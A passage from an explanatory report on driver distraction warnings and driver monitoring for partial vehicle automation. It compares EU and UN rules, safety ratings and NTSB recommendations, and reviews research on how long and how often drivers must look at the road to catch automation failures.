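No clause requires a camera, because the Commission wanted to leave room for other technologies. But the system has to detect whether the driver is looking at Area 3, and force on the steering wheel can't show that, so for now a camera or similar sensor is almost unavoidable. In *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, a study for the Commission, Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) found that most existing systems used cameras to track the driver's eyes and head.

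Drivers can turn off the warnings or the whole system, depending on what the carmaker allows. Whatever they turn off must come back on each time the driver starts the car. Under the 2019 regulation, switching off automatic emergency braking takes a sequence of actions, but the annexes don't require this for the distraction warning, so one button could be enough.

Carmakers may also let the European distraction warning turn off automatically while partial automation is on, if the automation has "an appropriate driver monitoring system." The annexes don't define "appropriate." The warning may therefore be inactive while the driver is supervising automation, and how well the car checks the driver's attention then depends on other rules.

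### How a car passes the European test

To check the warning, a test driver looks at up to 14 places in the car, such as each knee, the gear shifter and the glove box. The driver keeps looking at each one until the warning comes or is at least three seconds overdue. The driver tests each place twice, at a lower speed (20–35 km/h) and a higher one (50–65 km/h). The car gets an extra half second to respond, so a warning after four seconds is acceptable at the higher speed.

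If the car gives no warning, the testers try that place again, up to twice, with a different distracting activity each time. The car fails only if it misses all three looks. A system that missed one long look in five at random would miss three in a row 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so it would have about an 80% chance of passing all 28 tests (0.992^28). In practice, misses would probably cluster at places the camera covers poorly, which would make them easier to catch.

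The test driver's face is also easy for the camera to monitor. Unless the carmaker agrees otherwise, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Carmakers must separately submit evidence that their system works for a representative part of the driving population. Laxton and colleagues had recommended combining a limited test with evidence from carmakers because there was too little research on these systems to design an official test for a wide range of people.

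The test measures only whether a warning sounds. It includes no hazard, doesn't require the test driver to look up promptly, and doesn't record whether the warning helps a distracted person brake in time. It also doesn't count false alarms. The annexes require carmakers to minimize them but set no maximum. A car could therefore pass even if most drivers soon learned to ignore its warning.

### A similar rule for other countries

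In March 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted a distraction-warning regulation based on the European one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, records a vote of 35 to 0. The rule, UN Regulation No. 183, was expected to take effect on October 20, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026). Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations can use it to approve cars, but its adoption doesn't by itself oblige any country to require the system in cars.

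The Commission plans to adopt stricter European requirements by July 2027. It has named repeated short distractions, looking toward the back of the car and cognitive distraction as subjects to work on. The UN working group may take longer, since a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would give it until October 2028 to develop the next version of its rules.

### Watching a driver who is supervising the car

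UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect in September 2024 and specifically covers partial automation, under the term "driver control assistance systems". Its introduction accurately describes complacency, stating that as systems get better, drivers are likely to trust them more and supervise them less.

Under the older UN Regulation No. 79, the car only had to check for hands on the wheel. Mütze explains that it could wait 15 seconds before showing a warning and another 15 before making a sound, and that the steering assistance didn't have to switch off until a minute had passed. A car going 120 km/h travels two kilometers in that time.

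Regulation No. 171 requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The first request to hold the wheel must come within 5 seconds, or 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is still looking where they should. A separate sequence for the eyes applies above 10 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
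| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over the steering | 433 m |
| 18 seconds | Begun bringing itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

These are the latest permitted times, and a carmaker can act sooner or skip stages. If the driver's continued inattention makes the car begin more than one of these emergency stops, the car must lock the driver out of the system until the next time it starts. Autopilot was stricter in the Model 3 study, locking drivers out after one full sequence of ignored reminders.

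The rule covers more kinds of distraction than the European warning. Looking at the dashboard or instrument panel counts as looking away, a change that ETSC had proposed so that carmakers couldn't exempt a touchscreen just because it sometimes shows driving information. But the time limit is less strict. At 100 km/h, the car must warn a driver who is steering by hand after they look at their lap for 3.5 seconds, but it can wait 5 seconds when partial automation is on.

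Mütze argues that this is the wrong way around, because people using partial automation are more likely to be distracted. He reports that the 5-second limit came from adding the extra 1.5 seconds that the European rule allows in difficult conditions to its usual 3.5 seconds, which made the allowance part of the normal limit. The car keeps steering during those 5 seconds, but if it has failed to detect a stopped vehicle ahead, it may steer straight into it.

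Regulation No. 171 would allow BlueCruise's time limit and its very short reset, but it requires carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as making the driver look at the road for longer before the timer resets. It doesn't specify how many short looks are too many, so the strength of this protection depends on the carmaker and how demanding the approval authority is.

Authorities assess more than the distraction warning. They examine the carmaker's safety documents and test the car on tracks and public roads, and the carmaker has to monitor how the system performs after sale. Those records could eventually help show whether drivers step in when the automation fails, but approval itself depends on whether the car issues its requests and stops as required. UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly measure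 whether the driver is mentally engaged.

In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed changes that would let assisted driving systems drive hands-free on motorways and start maneuvers such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation (ETSC, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). Norway's representative welcomed the accompanying improvements to driver monitoring but had reservations about the other changes, because they might make the systems too similar to automated driving, in which nobody has to watch the road (GlobalAutoRegs session report). If drivers neither steer nor confirm maneuvers, keeping them attentive depends more on the camera that monitors them.

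### What the safety ratings add

Carmakers can sell a car that gets a poor safety rating, but ratings can set stricter standards than the law and change them faster. Euro NCAP looks for systems that detect shorter single glances away from the road than EU law requires, as well as repeated glances. IIHS rates the safeguards in partial automation systems.

| | What should trigger a warning | If the car falls short |
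|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | One look down of 3.5 seconds, or 6 seconds below 50 km/h | No approval for sale |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | One look away of 5 seconds, hands off the wheel for 5 to 10 seconds, or repeated short looks as defined by the carmaker | No approval under this regulation |
| Euro NCAP | One look away of 3 seconds, a total of 10 seconds away within 30, or phone use | Fewer points |
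| IIHS safeguard rating | Eyes off the road, or hands off the wheel or not ready to take it | Lower rating |

Euro NCAP's ten-second rule fills the largest gap in the European law. A driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for two seconds at a time would never reach the legal limit, but would reach Euro NCAP's on the fifth look. Treating phone use as a separate category also makes sense, because a phone can be anywhere in the car, including where a driver might have a good reason to look.

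IIHS puts more weight on what happens if the driver doesn't respond. For a good rating, alerts have to escalate quickly and reach the driver in more than one way. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should slow down, notify the manufacturer and keep the automation unavailable for the rest of the drive. IIHS also expects drivers to start or confirm every automated lane change, which is hard to reconcile with the UN proposal to let cars initiate overtaking. In its first ratings, published in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

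Both organizations judge the equipment. A good score is evidence that a car detects inattention and responds to it, so it is more useful than knowing only that the car has a camera. Neither organization measures how often owners miss hazards.

### The United States and China

The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its report on the BlueCruise crashes in March 2026. Carmakers decide whether to monitor the driver's eyes and how long to wait before an alert. NHTSA, which could write such a standard, has supported research on the subject, including the test-track experiments by Blanco and colleagues, but carmakers don't have to follow the findings.

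In letters dated April 14, 2026, NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations. The one most relevant to visual sampling asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of partial automation. These systems would have to:

- warn about short glances that add up over time;
- tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in the driver's line of sight;
- time their alerts, which should reach the driver through more than one sense, to keep the time spent looking away as short as possible.

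The European rule on distraction warnings requires neither of the first two. The NTSB also asked Ford to make the same changes, but only in its new vehicles. In addition, it wants Ford to prevent BlueCruise from operating unless automatic emergency braking is on, and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set it.

Three of the other recommendations concern oversight. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines for designing partial automation. It asked NHTSA to require cars to notify their manufacturers of certain crashes, and to record driver alerts and whether the monitoring system was working. These records would help show what drivers were doing before a failure.

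In 2020, the NTSB had already asked NHTSA to help develop performance standards for driver monitoring and then make them mandatory. It has now closed both requests, rating NHTSA's action as acceptable, and replaced them with the more specific one. It rated the response to its 2017 requests for better crash data as unacceptable. The NTSB asked for replies to its new letters within 90 days, but it can't force NHTSA or Ford to follow its recommendations.

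In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for partial automation, which it calls "combined driver assistance," and proposed that the standard take effect in 2027. Like Regulation No. 171, the draft would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze.

### Where the time limits come from

The European limits are a compromise with what the technology can do, rather than an estimate of how long a driver can safely look away. Laxton and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for any particular threshold and no agreement within the industry. Some research supported limits as strict as two seconds, but manufacturers were still struggling to make their systems accurate even at longer limits.

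ETSC thinks the Commission was too cautious. Some suppliers had told it that the draft reflected what the technology could do years earlier, and ETSC argued that regulators should push carmakers to improve instead of requiring what was already common. Suppliers have a commercial interest in stricter rules, but they may still be right. Euro NCAP's shorter limit also suggests that the law could be stricter, at least for cars whose makers are competing for a high rating.

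The evidence for a two-second limit comes largely from studies that recorded people during ordinary driving. Mütze cites a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues, in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He treats two seconds as the safe limit, but the finding doesn't mean that every shorter look is safe, since the danger also depends on the traffic and on how much the driver saw beforehand.

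An earlier review for the European Commission also describes the 2006 threshold differently, as a total of more than two seconds looking away from the road within any six-second period. Two looks of 1.2 seconds each would exceed that total, though neither is long. The finding therefore supports adding up short looks more than it supports shortening a timer that restarts after each one.

In discussing the expected benefits, the Commission cites estimates that distraction causes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe, and US estimates from NHTSA that it may contribute to 16% of fatal crashes and 22% of all crashes. It considers these figures too low, because investigators often can't tell afterward whether someone was distracted.

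These numbers measure the size of the problem, not how much of it the warning will solve. If distraction plays a part in 20% of crashes, a quarter of those involve a long look down, and the warning prevents half of that quarter, it would prevent 2.5% of all crashes. The quarter and the half are only illustrative, but any realistic estimate has to make similar reductions, because the warning does nothing about daydreaming, quick repeated glances or a phone held high.

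### Annoyance, enforcement and privacy

Stricter limits would produce more warnings, and drivers may start ignoring them, as some of the test-track drivers with two-second prompts may have done. This is the best argument against simply adopting a two-second limit. It doesn't justify leaving out a rule for accumulated glances, which could target only the drivers who keep looking away.

The right to turn the system off has a similar trade-off. Drivers can use it if the camera keeps misreading their faces, but so can people who just want to use their phones. Having the system turn back on automatically at every start is a reasonable compromise, although drivers can get into the habit of switching it off each time.

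Another objection is that the European system only warns. A driver can ignore the beeping and keep reading without triggering a slowdown or lockout. Stronger enforcement would be hard to defend during ordinary driving, because a car that brakes when its camera misreads someone's glasses could cause a crash. A lockout is easier to justify with partial automation, because it only withdraws a convenience the driver doesn't need. Regulation No. 171 and the IIHS ratings both include a lockout.

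Privacy is a more obvious concern, because the law effectively requires a camera pointed at every driver's face. Under EU rules, the system must not identify the driver or keep more data than it needs. It must process the data inside the car's own closed system, delete them immediately afterward, and give nobody else access to them.

These protections are strong on paper, but the spot check doesn't test whether a car deletes the data, so drivers have to rely on the carmaker and data protection authorities. The limits also apply only to the distraction warning, not to other uses of the same camera. If another feature uses the camera to recognize the driver and adjust the seat, for example, drivers have to rely on general data protection law.

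Deleting all the data would also make crashes harder to investigate. The NTSB could criticize BlueCruise's timer only because the car had saved data on some of the driver's glances. A 2026 proposal for crash recorders, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, would save much less. The recorder would store whether the distraction warning was on and how many seconds had passed since the last warning, with a similar entry for partial automation. In the San Antonio crash, it would have shown when the driver received the last alert, but not where he looked afterward.

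## How often and how long must a person look to catch a failure?

The European distraction rule limits how long a driver can look down but sets no minimum for how long the driver must then look back at the road. How often people need to look depends largely on how long a failure stays visible, and how long each look must last depends on what they need to notice.

### The chance of looking in time

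Suppose a person's looks at a display come at random, at an average rate of r per second, and a failure stays visible for T seconds. The chance of at least one look during that time is:

P = 1 − e^(−rT)

The chance of not looking at all during a failure is e^(−rT), where r is the average number of looks per second, T is the length of the failure in seconds, and e is about 2.718. For someone who looks once every 10 seconds on average, r is 0.1. If the failure lasts 10 seconds, rT equals 1 and the chance of at least one look is 63%. Looking twice as often raises it to 86%.

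| Average time between looks | Failure visible for 10 s | Failure visible for 2 s | Failure visible for 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 seconds | 86% | 33% | 18% |
| 2 seconds | 99% | 63% | 39% |
| 1 second | Almost 100% | 86% | 63% |

Even frequent checks are likely to miss a brief failure. To have a 95% chance of catching one that lasts a second, a person would have to look at the same place three times a second, which leaves no time for anything else. Designers can often help more by keeping evidence of the failure on the screen than by getting people to look more often. The chance of catching a failure depends only on r times T, so making it visible for ten times as long helps as much as looking ten times as often.

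In the 1993 complacency experiment, a shifted pointer stayed visible for ten seconds, and people with variable automation caught more than 80% of the faults. If they noticed the shift every time they looked at the pointer, random looks about six seconds apart on average would produce that result. Looking that often is fairly easy, which fits the finding that these people did their other tasks just as well.

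People also need time to respond, so T should cover only the period when a look would still leave enough time to do so. If responding takes 3 of the 10 seconds, someone who looks every 10 seconds on average has a 50% chance of looking in time, not 63%.

### Regular looks and long gaps

People don't look at random. An operator who checks a gauge exactly every 10 seconds will always look during a 10-second failure, so a regular scan catches more failures than random looks at the same rate. A flash or movement may also prompt an earlier look.

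Looks that come in bunches catch fewer failures than their average rate suggests. Suppose an operator checks a gauge every 2 seconds for 40 seconds, then reads a message for 20 seconds, and repeats this cycle. That makes 21 looks a minute, for which the formula gives a 97% chance of catching a 10-second failure. But a failure that starts in the first 10 seconds of reading will be over before the operator looks up, so the true chance is 83%. The average rate does not show this gap, so researchers should report the longest gaps as well.

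Drivers also choose when to look away. In *Drivers' Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios*, drivers went without a view of the road for one or two seconds at a time, and did so more when the road was less demanding. In the conditions with these interruptions, they looked straight ahead more than 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% in ordinary driving, and looked less at other road users.

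This is a sensible way to manage predictable risks, and it probably makes drivers better at catching them than the formula implies. But automation can fail on an easy road, when a driver feels safe looking away.

### How long drivers need to look at the road

The formula counts any look as enough, however short. Samuel and Fisher (2015), in *Evaluation of the minimum forward roadway glance duration*, tested how long drivers must look at the road between looks at something inside the car. Samuel's doctoral dissertation, *How Much Do In-Vehicle Tasks with Swapping, Switching and Spillover Effects Interfere* (2014), describes the experiment more fully.

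Forty-five people drove a simulator through eight scenes with hazards, many of them latent. Near each hazard, the road on the center screen alternately disappeared for two seconds and came back for one to four seconds, for 12 to 14 seconds in all. While the road was gone, some drivers saw a blank screen. Others saw 15 letters and had to count the t's, which imitated a task such as reading a display. A control group saw the road the whole time.

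In most scenes, Samuel judged anticipation by where drivers looked, as in the RAPT studies. The control group anticipated 83% of the hazards.

| What drivers saw between looks at the road | Road visible for 1 second at a time | Road visible for 4 seconds at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 43% | 75% |
| Letters to count | 35% | 68% |

Drivers did not slow down more in one condition than in another, so extra time to search the scene can't explain the difference. Each condition had only five drivers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the harm from one-second looks is large, and it appeared both with and without the letters.

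Brake lights and sudden movements usually help drivers notice a hazard. The control group anticipated 95% of the hazards with such a cue and 70% of those without one. When drivers saw the road for only a second at a time, the cues gave them no advantage. Short looks therefore seem to make drivers worse at detecting even fairly obvious hazards.

### Is seven seconds the minimum?

Samuel and Fisher conclude that drivers who alternate between the road and a simple task have to look at the road for at least seven seconds at a time. This figure is much less certain than the finding that short looks do harm, because it comes from extending a curve beyond the data. No driver in the alternating conditions saw the road for more than four seconds at a time.

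The curve in the dissertation approaches but never reaches a ceiling of 78.9%, which is 95% of the control group's 83% rate. Choosing a minimum of six or seven seconds is therefore a judgment about how close is close enough, and the dissertation gives both numbers in different places. Its methods chapter describes a slightly different calculation, which sets the ceiling at the full 83% and the minimum where the curve reaches 95% of it. With the same data, that gives about five seconds.

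The detection rates behind the curve are supposed to come from the drivers who counted letters, but they average 60%, which was the overall rate with the blank screen, not the 54% with the letters. The seven-second figure may therefore be based on the wrong group.

The results indicate that a one-second look at the road is too short. Drivers who had to count letters still did significantly worse than the control group when they saw the road for four seconds at a time.

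Drivers' thoughts also matter, because a minimum look length can't compensate for a mental task that continues during the look. In a second experiment with 40 drivers, some had to count aloud in threes while they looked at the road. Samuel estimated that no length of look would bring them up to the control group's level.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver never looked at the road for more than 0.4 seconds at a time, less than half the shortest time in Samuel's experiments. The comparison isn't exact, because the stopped Honda was in plain view and a driver can see very quickly that a car is there. It is harder to see that the car isn't moving, because at 75 mph, a stopped car 120 meters ahead looks only about 12% larger after 0.4 seconds.

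### Rebuilding a picture of the traffic

A driver who has to steer around a hazard also needs to know where the other cars are. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. Each video lasted between 1 and 20 seconds. Afterward, participants placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and judged whether each was faster or slower than their own.

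Participants got no better at judging where the cars were once the videos lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The cars in the videos traveled within 2.5 meters per second of the participant's own speed, a difference much harder to see than that of a stopped vehicle, so the result doesn't show that people need 20 seconds to recognize one.

Lu and colleagues also cite a 2016 simulator study by Samuel and colleagues in which automation handed control back to drivers with 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds of warning. Drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving themselves. The two kinds of experiment differ a lot, but both suggest drivers need several seconds to recover from looking away.

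Driver monitoring rules are written as if drivers recover faster. Under Euro NCAP's ten-second rule, as Seeing Machines describes it, a two-second look back at the road is enough to avoid a warning, so a driver who alternates between two seconds on the phone and two on the road would never get one. In Samuel's curve data, drivers with that pattern anticipated only 48% of the hazards. Requiring two seconds is still much better than requiring 0.2 seconds, as BlueCruise does.

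### Looks at the road before real crashes

Seppelt and colleagues found in 2017 that drivers' glances at the road, as well as away from it, help distinguish crashes from near-crashes in recordings of everyday driving. Bryan Reimer, an MIT engineer quoted by the blog Isegoria, describes failures of attention that begin well before a crash. According to the same article, drivers gradually lose track of their surroundings when their looks at a phone last longer than their looks back at the road.

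Seaman, Lee and colleagues (2017, *It's All in the Timing*) studied this with a version of the AttenD buffer that holds two seconds and refills about as fast as it drains. They analyzed the 20 seconds before 22 crashes in which the driver had been texting, along with 69 uneventful periods of texting and 171 uneventful periods with no other task.

| | Texting before a crash | Texting without a crash | No other task |
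|---|---|---|---|
| Average buffer level | 1.08 | 1.23 | 1.98 |
| Buffer level when texting began | 1.45 | 1.70 | – |
| Average length of texting | 10.3 s | 9.9 s | – |
| Time between the end of texting and the end of the period | 1.3 s | 3.6 s | – |

The periods before a crash ended when the dangerous event began. Drivers texted for about as long whether or not they crashed, and their average buffer while texting did not differ significantly. But the drivers who crashed started texting with a lower buffer and continued until closer to the event. Seaman and colleagues suggest that these drivers already knew less about the traffic when they started texting, and so made worse choices about when to look away.

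That is plausible, but 22 crashes is a small sample, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference in starting levels. The buffer also combines looks at the road with looks away from it, so the results don't show how much the looks at the road contributed. Those looks may have contributed more than the buffer implies, since it treats a driver as fully recovered after two seconds of watching the road, and Samuel's results suggest that recovery takes longer.

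In an earlier analysis, *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?*, Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan (2012) compared 24 ways of estimating distraction from glances in everyday driving. The length of the current look away predicted crashes and near-crashes better than the history of earlier glances did. The pattern of glances could still matter, because although a driver crashes during a particular look away, the earlier glances may help explain why the driver looked away at such a bad time.

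### The right place at the right time

A driver who watches the road for a full minute can still crash if they look down just as the car ahead stops. The minute of watching helps only if the driver saw something that made the danger predictable, such as brake lights farther ahead.

Looking in the wrong place can be just as useless. In one of Samuel's scenes, an intersection without signs or signals, drivers counted as having anticipated the hazard only if they looked left and right before entering and again afterward. A driver who stared straight ahead would have failed despite never looking away from the road. Kircher, Kujala and Ahlstrom argue in *Necessary and Unnecessary Glances* that safe driving requires some looks away from the road ahead, and that a driver who leaves them out is also inattentive.

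Staring ahead may even be a sign that a driver is thinking about something else. Angell, Perez and Soccolich (2015), in *Identification of Cognitive Load in Naturalistic Driving*, examined very long looks ahead and narrower scanning as possible markers of mental load. If a phone call made a driver stare at the center of the road, a researcher who measured only the share of time spent looking there would count the change as an improvement.

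### Why more time on the road may not mean more detection

Suppose one driver repeatedly watches the road for 4 seconds and a phone for 2, while another watches the road for 32 seconds and the phone for 8. The second driver looks at the road 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the first. But if a hazard stays visible for 5 seconds, the first driver will always look at the road during that time. The second will miss it completely if it appears in the first 3 seconds of an 8-second look at the phone, which is 7.5% of the time.

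Looks that are too short to be useful can also raise the percentage. Six half-second looks add as much to the total as one three-second look, but a driver probably learns less from them. For example, the test-track drivers with two-second prompts watched the road the most but were hardly more likely than unprompted drivers to look up during the silent drift.

In *Isolating the effect of off-road glance duration*, driving performance differed between displays and between road environments even when drivers' glance behavior was similar.

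In *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* (Wee, Song and Wolfe, 2026), twenty drivers watched 320 dashcam videos and reported where the hazards were, sometimes while also monitoring a second display away from the road. With the second task, they missed more hazards, and in about two-thirds of the misses they had never looked at the hazard. In the rest, they had looked at it and still missed it. A measure that only made drivers look at every hazard could therefore have prevented at most about two-thirds of the misses in this experiment.

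Wee and colleagues also gave eight drivers a warning when they looked away from the video for too long. The warning rarely came on when the limit was 1.5 seconds. A one-second limit triggered it often and may have reduced both kinds of miss, but eight drivers are too few to be sure.

### What a good test would measure

A test of any of these measures needs a failure that triggers no alert and that participants don't expect at that moment. It also needs a comparison group that faces the same failure without the measure. The researcher should vary when and where failures occur so that participants can't catch them by learning a single moment or place to check.

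| What to record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Looks before the failure: how often, how long, where, and the longest gaps | Whether the measure changed normal checking |
| Looks during the failure: time until the first look at the right place, and its length | Whether people missed the failure because they looked too late, too briefly or not at all |
| Looks after the failure | Whether the change lasts, or the failure itself made people check more |
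| Detection and the correct response | Whether better looking led to action |
| Response time | Whether people acted soon enough to prevent harm |
| False alarms | Whether people became more accurate or just reported more problems |
| Performance on other tasks | What people neglected in order to look more |

Response times are misleading if they leave out the people who never responded. Suppose 10 of 20 drivers in one group respond to a failure, taking two seconds on average, and 18 of 20 in another group respond, taking three. The first group looks faster, but half of its drivers missed the failure. It is fairer to compare the share of all drivers in each group who responded in time.

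False alarms matter for a similar reason. An operator who reports a fault every minute will catch nearly all of the real ones, but the false alarms would make the plant impossible to run. A driver who brakes hard for no reason may cause the crash that the measure was meant to prevent.

The hardest requirement to meet is the number of participants. Each person can be fully surprised only once, because after the first failure people expect another, as the AutoCAMS students did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention halves the share of people who miss the first failure, from 30% to 15%, a researcher needs about 120 people in each group. The test-track groups that received prompts had about 20 people each.

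## When people are looking, do they recognise the failure and act?

A driver who is watching the road still has to realize that the automation won't handle a hazard, and then steer or brake in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers do this once reminders have brought their eyes back to the road. In three test-track experiments, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation, supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then met an obstacle.

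### An obstacle behind the car ahead

The test car followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h on a track that was empty except for an obstacle. The obstacle was either a filled garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a stationary car. Drivers could first see it while coming through a curve, more than ten seconds before they reached it. The car ahead then blocked their view until it swerved aside, about three seconds before they reached the obstacle.

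In the first experiment, 30 drivers received short instructions to supervise the car and keep their hands off the wheel, but no reminders. Within half an hour, 11 had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver had started steering when the car braked by itself two seconds before impact.

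In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 76 drivers received attention reminders, which escalated if they kept looking away. An experimenter in the back seat watched each driver's face on video and triggered the reminders, so the results don't depend on how well a camera system can track eyes.

| | Second experiment | Third experiment, reminders about eyes | Third experiment, reminders about eyes and hands |
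|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| Preparation | Two-page manual | 30-minute class | 30-minute class |
| Hit the obstacle | 5 (31%) | 7 (23%) | 9 (30%) |

From 15 to 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders spent 93% of the time looking ahead, compared with 76% in the first experiment. The difference over the whole drive was smaller (82% in the second experiment and 79% in the first), but the reminders eliminated the very long looks away.

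Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. Between a day and two weeks earlier, most of the drivers in the third experiment had learned in class that the car could not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them.

The experiments don't show whether the reminders prevented any crashes, because the car braked by itself in the first experiment, so there is no crash rate for drivers without reminders to compare with the 28%. But reminders and training together were not enough to prevent every crash.

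### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation mismatch, in which a driver predicts that the automation will handle a situation and it doesn't. Such a driver may see the bag clearly and wait for the car to steer around it. By the time the driver realises that the car won't react, it may be too late to steer.

Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they realized too late that they needed to intervene. Others said they thought the car was in control. One driver trusted the car because it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far." In the second experiment, a driver reported almost steering but thinking the car would avoid the bag. Three of those who crashed in the third experiment said they realized early that they had to act, so a wrong expectation can't explain every crash.

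After the event, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle it. In the second and third experiments, the average was 6.2 for those who crashed and 3.8 for those who didn't. This gap may exaggerate how much the two groups differed beforehand, because drivers had a reason to choose a rating that justified hitting the bag or swerving around it.

In the second experiment, the car had also failed earlier, drifting into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that one type of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that their trust had recovered by then. The first explanation fits the behaviour of the AutoCAMS students, who became more careful only about the function that had failed. The drift may even have taught some drivers to wait, because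 the car eventually returned to its lane on its own.

### Surprised at the same time, but slower to steer

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers to find out when their responses began to differ. They recorded when each driver first showed surprise, for example by stretching to see farther down the road, and when they touched the wheel, steered or braked. They compared the 46 drivers who had reported high trust with the 26 who had reported low trust.

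| Median time before reaching the obstacle | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Started steering | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers started steering 0.8 seconds later than the others. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 16 meters in that time. All 21 drivers who crashed had reported high trust. None of them braked and, judging from the percentages, ten never steered and seven never touched the wheel.

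The type of obstacle also had more effect on when people noticed it than on when they acted. In the third experiment, drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier for the balloon car than for the bag, but they didn't start steering significantly earlier. Eight of 30 drivers hit the balloon car, and eight of 30 hit the bag.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues apply to driving in *Great expectations*. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep its prediction errors small. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows faster and faster. This growth soon alarms drivers who expect to brake themselves, but those who expect the car to brake can tolerate more of it, because what they see is still consistent with the car braking at the last moment.

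An earlier experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues cite supports this account. When adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, failed without warning, its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the system to keep that distance.

The theory explains less well why 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still predicting how the car ahead would move, while those who crashed were following the situation only in general terms. That is possible, but the experiments did not measure what drivers were predicting from moment to moment.

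### Do hands on the wheel help?

Half the drivers in the third experiment had to keep their hands on the wheel. If people crashed mainly because they needed time to reach for the wheel, this group should have steered sooner and crashed less. Instead, they started steering later (1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.6 for the others), and more of them crashed (nine, compared with seven). Neither difference was statistically significant. With 30 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the results don't suggest one.

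Holding the wheel may help more with steering failures than with obstacles such as a bag in the road, because a driver can feel the wheel turn the wrong way and may resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier test by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers handled a lane drift more successfully when the system made them hold the wheel after they ignored visual reminders. A 2025 study by Hussain and colleagues also found that drivers reacted faster to a silent failure with their hands on the wheel than off it.

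### Accurate and inaccurate promises

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested whether telling drivers what a car can do affects how they respond. At the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, 96 drivers used a car with automated steering that the researchers could make more or less capable. Some drivers learned in training that they would probably have to intervene, and others that they would need to only in rare circumstances. The training matched the car's capability for some drivers and overstated or understated it for others.

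After about 45 minutes on public roads, the drivers went to a test track, where they took turns texting, watching a video and driving without an extra task. On the seventh of 12 runs, one of two problems occurred without any alert. Either a safety driver in the back seat steered the car onto the right lane line with a hidden second steering wheel, or the car ahead swerved away to reveal a much slower one.

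Drivers whose training led them to expect more of the car had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before the surprise event. But neither the training nor the car's real capability significantly affected how long the event took to resolve.

The extra tasks had no significant effect either, even though drivers who were texting looked away from the road about 64 percentage points more than drivers with no task. Only about a third of the drivers were doing each task when the surprise came, so the study could have missed a real difference and is not good evidence that texting is harmless.

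The way the researchers measured responses also makes the result hard to interpret. They counted a reveal as resolved once the driver released the brake or the car's adaptive cruise control had matched the slower car's speed. Several attentive drivers left the braking to the car and said they wanted to "see what the car would do." Waiting worked because this car could slow down by itself, but drivers who made the same decision in the Volvo experiments crashed. Drivers can't easily tell these situations apart, and each time waiting works, they are more tempted to wait again.

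Thirteen drivers had still not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after six seconds.

The surprise did change drivers' behavior afterward. They spent more time with their hands on the wheel, and their time looking away during the video task fell by eight percentage points, even though the researchers had told them that no more surprises were planned. Their trust ratings did not fall significantly. This is further evidence that experiencing a failure can change how drivers monitor without much changing the trust they report. But because there was no second failure, we don't know whether these drivers would have responded better to one.

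### How much can more looking achieve?

If only people who are looking can avoid a crash, the share of drivers who avoid it is:

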